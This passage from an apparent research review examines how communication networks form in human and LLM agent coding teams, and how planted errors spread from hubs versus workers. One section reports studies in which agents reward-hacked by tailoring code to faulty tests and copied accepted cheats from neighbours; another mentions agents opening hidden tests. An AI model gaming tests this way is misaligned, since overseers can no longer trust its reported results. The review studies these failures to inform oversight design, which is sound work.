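The evidence that gaps lead to faults is fairly thin. Cataldo and colleagues found that developers completed change requests sooner when congruence was higher, but that result is about speed, not faults. Majumder and colleagues call the claim about faults the Herbsleb hypothesis, after a talk by the software researcher James Herbsleb. It holds that if two pieces of code interact and their programmers do not, that code is more likely to have bugs.

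*Putting it All Together* supports part of this. It combined records of who had worked on each component with the dependencies between components, and tested the resulting network on Vista and six releases of Eclipse. The network predicted failures more accurately than either kind of information alone. But it was built only from work and dependencies, so the result does not show that the missing conversations caused the failures.

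### What a team loses with a central member

Central people can still be important. In 1951, the psychologist Harold Leavitt published an experiment in which groups of five had to find the one symbol that appeared on all their cards. They could communicate only by passing notes, and Leavitt decided who could write to whom. In the "wheel", four people could each exchange notes only with a fifth person in the middle. In the "circle", each person could exchange notes with two neighbours, and nobody was in the middle. The circle groups sent more messages and made more errors than the wheel groups, although their members enjoyed the task more.

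Unlike the defect studies, this was an experiment, so the difference can be attributed to the layout. But the task was very simple. In 1964, Marvin Shaw reviewed the research that followed and found that centralised groups tended to do better on simple problems and decentralised groups on complex ones. Software is usually closer to the complex problems, since someone who has to combine everyone's partial knowledge can become overloaded.

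Central members also matter because of what they know. Meneely surveyed developers from Linux, PHP and Wireshark, received 124 responses and found that colleagues were more likely to name central developers as experts on the project. Losing such a person can stall a project. The truck factor, named for the possibility that a truck hits someone on the team, is the number of people whose departure would do so. Meneely suggests estimating this risk by removing a developer from the network and checking whether the rest stays connected, but leaves this conjecture for others to test.

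The truck factor measures how much losing someone would harm a team, while the defect studies mostly measure how often faults occur in a given place, so the two can point to different parts of the same team. In the invented team, if Ana left, Ben and Chloe would lose their only shared contact and the only person who understood the order form. A mistake in something she told both of them could also do more damage than a mistake in a note to one. But the most likely fault is in the invoice totals, which Ana never touches. Having Ben learn the order form would protect the team against her departure, and sending one taxed invoice through to the ledger would check the totals.

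## Experiments on agent coding teams: does a core form?

Researchers who study human teams are limited to what a repository kept. With agent teams, they can log every message and file edit, then repeat the task with the same team to see whether the pattern recurs. Destefanis and Aste did this in 1,902 runs with teams of one to sixteen agents.

### Two ways of dividing the work

Each agent was a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could message any other agent or the whole team, and it could read and write shared files where the rules allowed. A run counted as a success only if the finished program passed every hidden test.

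In the **distributed task**, the team wrote one function that processes customer orders. The researchers split its specification into four parts: the input and output format, the rules for a valid order, the discounts, and the sorting. No agent received the whole specification, and none knew who had the other parts. In some runs, the researchers deliberately gave two agents conflicting rules about whether an order for zero items was valid.

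In the **chained task**, the program was a series of steps, and each agent owned one or more consecutive steps. An agent had a full description of its own steps but knew only the name of the step before them, so neighbouring agents had to agree during the run on how their parts would fit together. The main version had four steps, and longer versions had eight or sixteen.

Teams either had no leader or had one agent whose prompt named it the coordinator. The other agents' prompts did not mention this. The researchers also varied whether teams could coordinate through files. They usually ran each combination ten times, and ran the leaderless teams in two batches.

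### No agent dominated the messages

Destefanis and Aste looked for hubs by testing whether any channel between two agents carried significantly more of an agent's traffic than it would if traffic were spread evenly. In teams of eight agents, none of the 1,170 channels in the distributed task did, and only 2 of the 1,077 in the chained task did. The results were no different for teams with a named coordinator.

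This test examines channels, so it detects a hub only if the hub's traffic makes some channels very lopsided. In the usual formula for such a filter, the probability that a channel carries a share *s* or more of an agent's traffic by chance is

p = (1 − s)^(k − 1),

where *k* is the number of channels the agent has. With seven channels and a 5% cut-off, a channel has to carry about 39% of the agent's traffic to stand out.

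Suppose seven agents send one message to each colleague, and the eighth sends two to each. The eighth agent sends 14 of the 63 messages, or 22%, but only a quarter of the messages each colleague receives come from it, so the test misses it. The test would detect it only if it sent each colleague at least four times as many messages as the others do, which is more than a third of the team's total. The result therefore rules out an agent that sent most of a team's messages, but a somewhat busier agent could have gone unnoticed.

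Giving one agent the title of coordinator did not reliably improve results either. The title was most likely to help in the planted conflict, where somebody had to settle which rule applied. With four agents and files allowed, 8 of 10 coordinator teams succeeded, compared with 12 of 20 leaderless teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With eight agents and files forbidden, all 20 leaderless teams succeeded, compared with 6 of 10 coordinator teams.

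That second difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the eight-agent runs with the hidden tests inaccessible. Agents in the main runs had been able to open them. Across the three file rules, 69 of 91 leaderless teams (76%) and 69 of 93 coordinator teams (74%) succeeded. Success is an imperfect measure of leadership here because the tests accepted only one of the two conflicting rules, so a team could settle the dispute in an orderly way and still fail by choosing the other one.

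### The task set the shape of the network

The two tasks produced very different networks. The table gives the average number of partners per agent in leaderless teams, using the same two-message rule for links.

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 0.90 of 1 | 2.92 of 3 | 5.47 of 7 | not run |
| Chained | 0.90 of 1 | 1.57 of 3 | 2.99 of 7 | 0.28 of 15 |

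In the distributed task, where each agent had a piece of the same specification, nearly every agent talked to every other agent. An agent's partners also tended to be partners of each other. With eight agents, 81% of such pairs were linked, compared with 38% in the chained task, where agents mostly needed to settle things with their neighbours.

The figure for sixteen agents comes from the sixteen-step chain, where those teams still sent about 47 messages per run, the same as teams of eight, but most were broadcasts to the whole team. Messages to a single named agent fell from 34.6 per run with eight agents to 12.2 with sixteen, while broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0. In 12 of the 20 runs with sixteen agents, the agents used only broadcasts.

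A network built from pairs of agents leaves out broadcasts, so one agent could send most of the announcements in such a team without appearing central. This omission also weakens the hub result for the smaller chained teams. In the four-agent teams, only 61% of messages in the chained task named a single recipient, compared with 97% in the distributed task.

When the researchers required eight-agent teams on the distributed task to coordinate through files, direct messages fell from roughly 10,500 tokens per run to 1,700, and the agents' total output fell by about 42%. On the chained task, where agents were already passing work through files, the same rule raised output by about 10%. Someone comparing two teams by their messages might conclude that one coordinated much less, when its coordination had only moved into files.

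### The agents that sent the most knew the least

In the distributed task, four of the eight agents had no part of the specification yet sent 62% of the messages, averaging 13.7 each per run compared with 8.4 for the other four. By the shortcut applied earlier to Apache, the Gini coefficient is at least 0.12, which is the group's 62% share of messages minus its 50% share of members. The inequality within a single run was probably larger, since these figures are averages over many runs.

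This inequality is mild, but it makes it harder to find the important agents by counting messages. In the simplest version of the task, only one agent held each part of the specification, and the rest of the team could get that part only from that agent. The four agents that held these parts were the half of the team that sent fewer messages. In the Jazz team whose messages Licorish and MacDonell coded, by contrast, the two members who communicated most also supplied most of the information.

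Destefanis and Aste's explanation, that these agents had to ask for everything, is plausible, but the network records who sent each message and when, not why. An agent with no part of its own might also gather all four parts and then answer other agents' questions, becoming a gatekeeper by the end of the run. To distinguish the two cases, an overseer would need to know which agents were asking and which were answering, or at least which agent first supplied each fact.

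Teams can also end up with extra agents outside the experiment, for example when someone starts eight agents on a job that divides naturally into four. The most active agents may then be the ones with the least to contribute.

### One rounding rule, two owners

The rounding disagreement described earlier arose in the eight-step chain, which produces invoices. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs. All ten eight-agent runs failed at the boundary between step 7, which computes tax, and step 8, which formats the invoices.

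The specification did settle when to round. The agent on step 7 was supposed to pass on the tax unrounded, and the agent on step 8 was supposed to round every figure once, at the end. But each agent saw only its own half of this rule. In smaller teams, one agent was responsible for both steps and could reconcile them.

Even a tiny difference of this kind can make a program fail an exact test. In an invented example, three items each carry a tax of 1.004. Rounding each amount to two decimal places before adding gives 3.00, while adding first and rounding once gives 3.01. The program runs either way, and someone who checks one agent's code against that agent's instructions finds nothing wrong.

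The agents discussed rounding in all ten failed runs and sent more messages than the four-agent teams that usually succeeded, so a lack of communication did not cause the failures either. An overseer who searched the logs for boundaries with no messages, as in the congruence method, might have missed this one.

Where a chain is divided seems to matter more than how many pieces it is divided into. With sixteen agents, the sixteen-step chain had fifteen boundaries between owners instead of seven, and all 20 runs succeeded when files were allowed. In the eight-step chain, a single boundary that split a rule between two agents was enough to break the chain. Whoever assigns the steps already knows where the boundaries are, but finding the dangerous one requires reading the two agents' instructions side by side.

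Destefanis and Aste found the cause by comparing the specification, the transcripts and the identical failures across runs, not from the network. In the wider set of runs, network measures explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Failed runs tended to have more messages and file writing, while successful ones tended to have more reading. The extra messages may be a result of the failure, since a team in trouble has more to repair.

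### A chief executive and eighty agents

A team writing a small Python function may have little reason to develop leaders. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger project, in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository.

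Anthropic tried three prompts. In one, it told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, it prescribed teams such as core programming and play testing. In the third, it made one agent the "CEO" and told later agents to take assignments from it, which went further than Destefanis and Aste, who told only the coordinator about its role. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were poor under all three.

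The model made much more difference. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, sets of changes that wait for someone to merge them into the main code. In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but the teams merged few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, largely because they stayed out of one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the share of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted toward the files where the agent wrote more itself. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent had a low score. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked in shared files and still merged most of their changes.

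In the human studies, files with strong ownership sometimes had fewer faults. An agent team can apparently achieve strong ownership by avoiding shared work, which prevents conflicting edits but does not ensure that the separate parts work together. In such a team, the list of files that many agents edit would be short, and an overseer would have more reason to test the parts together.

The experiment doesn't show whether a core formed. The code-sharing score describes the median agent, so it would barely change if two or three agents did most of the merging. A poor game also doesn't prove that the "CEO" was peripheral, since that agent could have handled a lot of communication without improving the result.

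Another of Anthropic's experiments does suggest that identical agents can become different from one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. An agent that has spent hours on one kind of flaw knows things the other agents don't, and many human gatekeepers start out by having this kind of specialist knowledge.

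### A finding of growing elites

Venkatesh and Cui (2026) found in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* that a small group's share of the work grew with team size, which seems to contradict Destefanis and Aste. They ran teams of 8 to 512 agents on tasks from four benchmarks, covering coding, planning, reasoning and question answering.

They did not count messages. Their unit was the claim, a piece of reasoning such as a proposed solution, a revision or an objection. A claim and everything that later builds on it form a cascade, and the researchers measured how unequally agents contributed. Their table of results gives these figures:

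| Agents | Top agent's share | Top 10% of agents' share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 7% | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 8% | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 11% | 29% | 0.39 |

The first entry, 4%, is impossible because the busiest agent in a team of eight must do at least one eighth of the work, or 12.5%. It also conflicts with the 17% beside it. The top tenth of eight agents can hardly mean anyone but the busiest agent, so the two figures should match. Reading the column as the top 1% of agents does not work either, since 1% of eight is less than one agent.

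Another of their tables gives an oddly high average Gini of 0.37 over all conditions. This is higher than the figure for 8, 32 or 128 agents, and would make sense only if the average covered mainly the largest teams. The rise in Gini may still be right, but these errors are a reason not to rely on the exact values.

The Gini still rises with team size after dividing each value by the maximum for its team size, from 0.23 for eight agents to 0.39 for 512, so its lower ceiling in small teams does not explain the rise. Chance is a more serious problem, because Venkatesh and Cui compare their results with perfectly equal shares, and random variation also produces unequal shares. If 512 agents made an average of two claims each, distributed at random, the Gini would be about 0.39 without any elite. Their largest cascade had 1,320 events, fewer than three per agent in a team of that size, so chance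 could account for much of the inequality.

Their more direct evidence is about how agents choose what to work on. In their model, the probability that agents return to a claim is proportional to *x* to the power β, where *x* is the activity the claim has already attracted. If β is 0, past activity makes no difference, and if it is 1, a claim with ten times the activity is ten times as likely to be worked on next. For GPT-4o-mini, the language model used in the main experiments, they estimate β at 0.16, so a claim with ten times the activity is only about 1.4 times as likely to be next. This advantage is modest, though real if it persists over many steps.

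Merging was also less common in the busiest parts of these teams. In the median cascade, 19% of events merged several claims into one, compared with 8% in the largest 1% of cascades, where delegation and contradiction made up most of the rest. When the researchers forced a merge whenever too many branches had built up, task success rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and the communication pattern. A high share of the activity was a poorer sign that an agent was finishing work than it was in Jazz, where the core resolved most of the tasks.

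Even the largest agent teams divided the work fairly equally by human standards. At 512 agents, the top tenth did 29% of the work, whereas the top 4% of Apache's contributors made over 83% of the recorded changes. The comparison is rough because people had years to pull ahead and the agents had 20 steps.

### How agents can build a hub

Hubs can form among identical agents when information is hard to get. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave decisions to groups of four agents. Each agent had only some of the facts, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong answer. Each agent had the right to read one message and could give that right to another agent. An agent that collected enough rights could read everything.

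With Qwen3.8-27B, one agent became a hub in 34.5% of runs. Letting agents transfer their reading rights raised the group's accuracy from 50% to 68%, and adding a round of planning raised it to 82%. Groups with a hub assigned by the researchers reached a close 86%. When He and colleagues capped how many messages any one agent could read, the agents formed relays instead, with some passing on what others had told them.

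Hubs were rare with other models, appearing in 4.5% of runs with gpt-oss-120b and in none with the remaining four. A self-organised group used as many tokens as about 21 agents working alone, roughly twice as many as a group with an assigned hub, because its agents spent so much effort negotiating transfers and waiting. The hub solved a shortage that the researchers had created. In a version where agents simply forwarded the facts they had, accuracy reached 96% and the group used as many tokens as about six agents working alone.

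Destefanis and Aste's agents had no such shortage, since any of them could ask any other and read all the replies, which may be part of the reason no hub formed. He et al. also found that a prompt could produce the hub at less than half the cost of letting the agents work it out. Their prompt described who should hand over reading rights and what the receiving agent should do with them, whereas the title "coordinator" alone, which proved useless, gives the rest of the team nothing to do differently.

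Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied agents that differed from one another. Preferential attachment means that members who already have many links attract more. The networks began with four agents and grew over 100 steps. At each step, one agent wrote a pitch asking another to collaborate, and the other decided how many tokens, how many rounds and how much reasoning to grant.

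Agents running a stronger model usually became more influential than those running a weaker one from the same family. Roles also affected influence. When every agent ran the same model, those told to explain answers gained more influence than those told to verify them, and they usually kept this lead even when the verifiers had the stronger model. An overseer therefore could not assume that the most influential agent was the most capable.

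The experiment's design built in some of this pattern. A central program chose which agents met, and it favoured types that had already attracted more communication, such as explainers. The agents then added their own preferences. Each agent's prompt also gave the model and role of the agent it met, so agents did not have to learn from experience which colleagues were stronger. Agents present from the beginning had more time to collect links than those that arrived near the end, which would create some inequality even without preferences.

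Separate evidence suggests that visible popularity can reinforce itself. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapts an experiment in which people chose among 48 songs. Across 13 language models, the average Gini coefficient for the songs' popularity was 0.45 when agents chose independently and 0.79 when earlier choices strongly influenced them. The agents were choosing songs, so this does not show that they pick colleagues in the same way. But a similar process could arise in a team that displays how often others have consulted each agent.

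### Why the results differ

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, once the differences in method are side by side.

| Study | Agents | Work | Who could contact whom | What the researchers measured | Sign of a core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destefanis and Aste | 1–16 | Small Python programs | Anyone | Messages between pairs | No dominant hub |
| Anthropic, game | 10–80 | A browser game | Anyone, through a forum and repository | Merged changes, code sharing | Unknown |
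| Venkatesh and Cui | 8–512 | Coding and other benchmark tasks | Fixed by the researchers | Claims | Gini rising from 0.20 to 0.39 |
| He and colleagues | 4 | Decisions with scattered facts | One message each, with transfers | Reading rights | Hubs in 34.5% of runs with one model |
| Zhang and Krishnamurthy | Growing from 4 | Questions and debates | Partners chosen partly by past prominence | Communication granted | Some models and roles more central |

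The two studies hardly disagree at eight agents, the only team size in Venkatesh and Cui's table of results that Destefanis and Aste also tested. A Gini of 0.20 for claims is low and compatible with message traffic in which no agent dominates. The stronger concentration appears in teams of hundreds of agents, which Destefanis and Aste did not test.

The two measures could also give different results within the same team. One agent might send forty questions without making a claim, while another starts a large cascade by posting a single plan. An overseer looking for the source of a shared assumption would learn more from the cascade, but only if the logs record which earlier statement each later one builds on.

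Venkatesh and Cui also set which agents could communicate with each other, and this layout affected how concentrated the work became. With GPT-4o-mini, the top tenth of agents did 17% of the work in chains, 21% in hierarchies and 32% in stars, where everything passes through one agent. The share was also 32% in fully connected teams, so an imposed centre can't be the whole explanation. The share varied less by type of work, from 20% for question answering to 24% for coding and 30% for planning.

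These experiments don't closely match the work of a company's agents on its own code. Destefanis and Aste used synthetic tasks with fixed right answers, so their agents never had to work with an old codebase or a customer who changes the requirements. They also used only one model, Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer recent. Sonnet 5 agents coordinated very differently from Sonnet 4.6 agents in Anthropic's game, so the newer model might well produce another kind of network on the same Python tasks.

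The patterns were not always stable, even with one model. On the chained task, Destefanis and Aste's two batches differed by only about 7% in a typical comparison. On the distributed task, the batches differed significantly in 13 of the 27 comparisons. In the most extreme case, teams with identical instructions averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. An overseer who identifies the busiest agents from a single run might therefore pick agents that would not be the busiest in another run.

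The largest gap concerns enforced routing, where agents can reach one another only through a coordinator. Destefanis and Aste gave one agent a title but left every channel open, so their experiment provides little evidence about an orchestrator that controls what its workers receive. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) came closer to testing this by comparing eight ways of organising agents across 25,000 tasks. Teams in which agents acted in a fixed order but chose their own roles outperformed both centrally coordinated teams, by 14%, and fully autonomous teams, by 44%. Dochkina also reports that hierarchies formed spontaneously, and that models below a certain level of ability did better with rigid structures than with autonomy.

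Those results measure how well teams performed, but an overseer also needs to know what passes through the coordinator and what the coordinator leaves out.

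## Planted-error experiments: does a mistake at the centre do more harm?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an orchestrator's failure does wider damage than a single worker's. Researchers can test this by planting the same false statement first in a hub and then in a worker, and counting how many agents come to rely on it each time.

These experiments measure how much harm an error does, but they cannot show how often a hub makes errors, because the researchers plant the errors themselves.

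### A model of how errors spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the team as a network in which each agent has a link to every agent that reads its output. It follows a single false claim through the network. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each reader with probability β and drops it with probability δ.

An agent that reads several colleagues may get the claim from any of them. If two of them hold it and β is 0.3, the agent escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and adopts the claim with probability 0.51. In general,

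chance of adoption = 1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ),

where sⱼ is the probability that colleague *j* already holds the claim, and the product covers every colleague the agent reads.

While few agents hold the claim, such overlaps are rare and the chances nearly add up. A single step then updates the whole team:

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here s lists every agent's probability of holding the claim, A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. After enough rounds, the probabilities settle into fixed proportions, given by the principal eigenvector of A. From then on they all grow or shrink by the same factor each round, 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The error spreads if βρ is greater than δ.

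The eigenvector gives each agent a weight. If all links run both ways, an error's early growth is proportional to the weight of the agent where it started.

Suppose a star has one hub and eight workers that exchange messages only with the hub. The hub has weight *h* and each worker has weight *w*. Multiplying by A replaces each agent's weight with the sum of its partners' weights, so the hub gets 8*w* and each worker gets *h*. The proportions stay the same only if 8*w* = ρ*h* and *h* = ρ*w*. Together these give ρ² = 8, so ρ is √8, or about 2.8, and the hub's weight is about 2.8 times a worker's. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.71 for the hub and 0.25 for each worker.

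The hub has eight times as many links as a worker but only 2.8 times the weight, because a worker's error is one step from the hub and can spread from there. The number of workers also affects whether an error grows or dies out. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, an error grows in the star with eight workers, where βρ is 0.28, but dies out in a star with three, where βρ is 0.17.

This advantage applies only to the early rounds. If agents never drop the claim and keep talking, everyone eventually adopts it wherever it started.

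### Hub against worker

Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams. Two of the frameworks used a star layout, in which a central hub agent connects to the workers. In those two, they compared planting an error at the hub with planting it at a worker. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved.

| Framework | Infection rate, error planted in the hub | Infection rate, error planted in a worker | Ratio |
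|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

Errors planted at the hub did far more harm in both, and by a wider margin than the eigenvector predicts. For teams of four agents, like these, the predicted early ratio is √3, or about 1.7. The model probably underestimates the gap because it uses the same β for every link. Workers receive the hub's messages as instructions, but the hub receives a worker's message as a report, which it can leave out of its next instruction.

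The figures for workers may be low because the worker given the planted notice often didn't use it, rather than because the hub caught the error. If the infection rate is the share of agents holding the claim, as in the model, a worker that repeated the notice but convinced no other agent would produce a rate of 25%. Rates of 16% and 10% would then mean that in many runs even that worker never used the notice, perhaps because the hub gave it no task involving the data source.

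The researchers had put the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which an agent has little reason to doubt. Errors spread much less when they arrived as a plain claim in an ordinary message. Such claims rarely corrupted the final result, although one combination of framework and task was corrupted in 47% of runs. When the researchers reworded the claim to sound like company policy, it corrupted every LangGraph run but only 32% to 52% of CrewAI runs, depending on the task. Both frameworks use a star layout, so the layout alone does not determine how much damage an error does.

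Xie and colleagues also tested an automated checker, and this test gives more direct evidence about where to place oversight. The checker split messages into single claims and blocked any that contradicted claims it had already confirmed. It could also look up uncertain claims, and the researchers varied which agents' claims it looked up. They counted an agent as a hub if it combined, summarised or decided.

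| Uncertain claims looked up | Runs without a corrupted result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 21,227 |
| Those from hubs | 93% | 30,844 |
| All | 94% | 57,610 |

Blocking contradictions from any agent provided most of the protection. When agents only reviewed their own messages, 32% of runs avoided a corrupted result. Looking up only the hubs' claims provided most of the remaining gain and used about half the resources of looking up everyone's.

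Checking the hub made the largest difference in LangGraph. With the company-policy wording, it raised the share of uncorrupted runs from 58% to 86%, and checking everybody did no better. With a wording that presented the claim as a security warning, the share was 77% whether nobody, only the hub or everybody was checked. Checking only the hub saved almost nothing in LangGraph compared with checking everybody, probably because most claims there pass through the hub.

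### Prominent agents also spread the truth

A prominent agent can spread a correction as easily as a mistake. Zhang and Krishnamurthy let their agents form networks, then kept the links unchanged for five more rounds of communication on 50 questions. When the prominent agents were the more reliable ones, correct answers became more common and hallucinations (false statements the models made up) became rarer. The reverse happened when the prominent agents were less reliable.

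They also report that both hallucinations and truthful evidence reached more of the network when they came from central agents than from peripheral ones. However, their plotted results compare the two kinds of network, so they support this second finding less directly. All the agents ran the same model, so the differences in reliability came from their roles.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then reduced how much the prominent agents could communicate to the others. Answers improved modestly where the prominent agents were less reliable, but got worse where those agents were more reliable. Limiting a prominent agent's influence therefore makes sense only if the overseer has some evidence about the quality of that agent's work.

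Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied the hub's ability in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Teams of seven agents judged whether claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In teams that mixed GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5, the central decision was correct 82% of the time when GPT-4o was the hub and 77% when GPT-3.5 was, so stronger workers did not fully make up for a weaker hub.

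The hubs also agreed more often with workers that ran the same model. The GPT-3.5 hub's decision matched 81% of the GPT-3.5 workers' verdicts and 69% of the GPT-4o workers', although the GPT-4o workers were correct more often. An overseer who read only the hub's conclusion would not see when the more accurate workers had disagreed.

Some of the hub's influence was built into the experiment, because the formula that combined the verdicts in the mixed teams gave the hub's verdict as much weight as those of three equally confident workers. The models are also old, and a yes-or-no judgement leaves out much of what an orchestrator does in a software team.

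### More links help with checking but spread errors

Links between workers would let them compare notes without relying on the hub, but would also give errors more ways to spread. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a team can have enough links for workers to compare notes without having so many that errors spread too easily.

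In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, independently of the others. To be right 90% of the time by majority vote, an agent must hear from at least 16 colleagues. Errors travel along the same links. If every agent has *k* links, the expected number of colleagues that one mistaken agent misleads is

R = qτk,

where τ measures how strongly each link exposes a colleague to the error and q is the probability that an exposed colleague accepts it. An error tends to multiply if R is above 1.

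With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, R stays below 1 for up to 24 links, so anything from 16 to 24 links meets both requirements. If q is two thirds, R is 1.28 at 16 links, and no arrangement meets both. Making agents more sceptical would then help more than rearranging them. The assumption of independence is optimistic because copies of one model often make the same mistake, so hearing from 16 of them may add little.

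The calculation also assumes that adding readers doesn't weaken any link. Niu and colleagues show that if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, the threshold for early spread no longer depends on the layout. In the star with eight workers, each of the hub's links would then carry one eighth as much as a worker's single link, and the hub would lose its advantage in this simple model. An orchestrator that posts one plan for everybody is closer to the original assumption, since each worker can read the whole plan, while one that divides a limited number of words among separate briefs is closer to the case with fixed communication.

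Niu and colleagues also ran a test with six grok-4.3 agents. With two, four and five links per agent, a planted error misled an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours respectively. However, the prompts gave every source a reliability score, and the agents followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The researchers gave two of the six positions private information with a lower score than the false report, so on average a third of the neighbours had to accept it. The test confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence of how readily agents believe one another's mistakes.

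In the Snopes experiment, teams without a hub showed a similar trade-off. When each GPT-4o agent heard from six others instead of two, accuracy rose from 79% to 85% and the agents agreed sooner. But Han and colleagues found that the teams with more connections also reached more wrong verdicts with high confidence. An overseer should therefore not treat quick, confident agreement as proof that the team has checked its answer.

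### Shared inputs and second routes

Sometimes a shared document is more central to a team than any of its members. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors either in the agents' shared task input or in one agent's input. They tested six team layouts on questions that required evidence from several documents. Errors in the shared input reduced average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points for errors in a single agent's input.

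The comparison is uneven, because a shared error reaches several agents at once and may leave none of them with a correct copy. But an error in a software team's shared specification would have the same effect, so checking the specification before the agents start could prevent more harm than watching any one of them.

The harm also depends on whether the team can recover lost information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed or altered messages in teams that handled web, office and software tasks. In one layout, a worker's evidence went through a verifier to the agent that made the final decision. In another, it went to a supervisor. Only about 3% of runs with a fault succeeded in either layout. A third layout added a direct route from the worker to the final decision-maker, and 53% of its runs with a fault succeeded.

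The researchers sent an intact copy of the evidence along the direct route, so this result shows the value of an undamaged second copy more than that of a flat team. A second route carrying the same mistake would not have helped.

The timing of a fault could matter as much as its location. In website administration tasks, teams without the direct route still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing an observation partway through, because the worker could often look again. These teams always failed when the worker's final handover went missing. The worker would have the same centrality in both cases in a network of who talks to whom.

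Missing details were especially hard to notice. 76% of the failures caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign. Omissions from an orchestrator's summary could also go unnoticed.

### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Agents can also copy each other's bad behaviour. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering the design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests, so an honest agent could either fail the test or report it.

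In the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, 4% cheated when they saw only honest work, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 agents never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw an accepted cheat.

To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent read the latest code of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

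Those later cheating neighbours weren't assigned at random, so part of the gap could come from problems that led to more cheating everywhere. But experiments in which Vaid controlled what the agents saw support the same conclusion. For another model, gpt-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the shared record raised cheating from 9% to 86%.

These experiments could not test whether **the starting position** affects the spread, because every agent had six neighbours and there was no hub to compare with a peripheral member. In half of the designs the network was a grid that wrapped around at the edges, which made all positions equivalent. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in the grids, but the experiment had little power to distinguish this difference from chance. An agent with only six readers can still start a wide spread, and oversight limited to hubs would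 not have covered any agent in these networks.

In a separate test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the shared record and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. Checking work before other agents can read it would therefore be safer. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the large networks at 12% instead of 30%. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

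### How well planted errors represent real ones

Planted-error experiments could easily exaggerate how far ordinary mistakes spread, because researchers often plant errors that differ from the ones agents make. A false notice in an agent's standing instructions, for example, carries unusual authority. Xie and colleagues also fitted their model using random codewords, which agents had no reason to reject because a codeword cannot be false. The fitted values of δ, the model's correction term, were at or near zero, and without correction almost any error in the model would grow.

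Crude errors can also spread less than natural ones. Vaid found that agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Natural mistakes may also be harder to notice. In the failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the first symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation and 5 steps after a fabricated fact, though there were only ten misread observations. Planted errors are usually false facts, so experiments may miss some of the mistakes that take longest to produce symptoms.

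This problem affects comparisons between hub and worker less than it affects absolute infection rates, because the hub and the worker receive the same artificial error. The comparison still depends on the team's layout. In the CrewAI and LangGraph teams, workers communicated mainly through the hub and had little chance to check its claims with one another. Destefanis and Aste's agents could ask anyone, and no dominant hub formed. The large ratios therefore apply best to orchestrators that control what their workers receive. Even in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment, where the agents helped form the network, the links stayed fixed during the test, so agents could not stop listening to a colleague that had misled them.

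Companies can run this comparison on their own teams by planting a harmless false detail in a test copy of the project, first in the orchestrator's plan and then in one worker's report. They can then count how many later files depend on it in each case. Yu and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of full runs. They measured how each agent responded to altered input, then combined the responses along the team's links to predict a ranking of harm. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual one, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. Ranking by centrality would treat two agents with the same number of links alike, even though they can respond very differently to the same mistake.

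## Post-mortems of failed runs: where faults begin and which checkpoints find them

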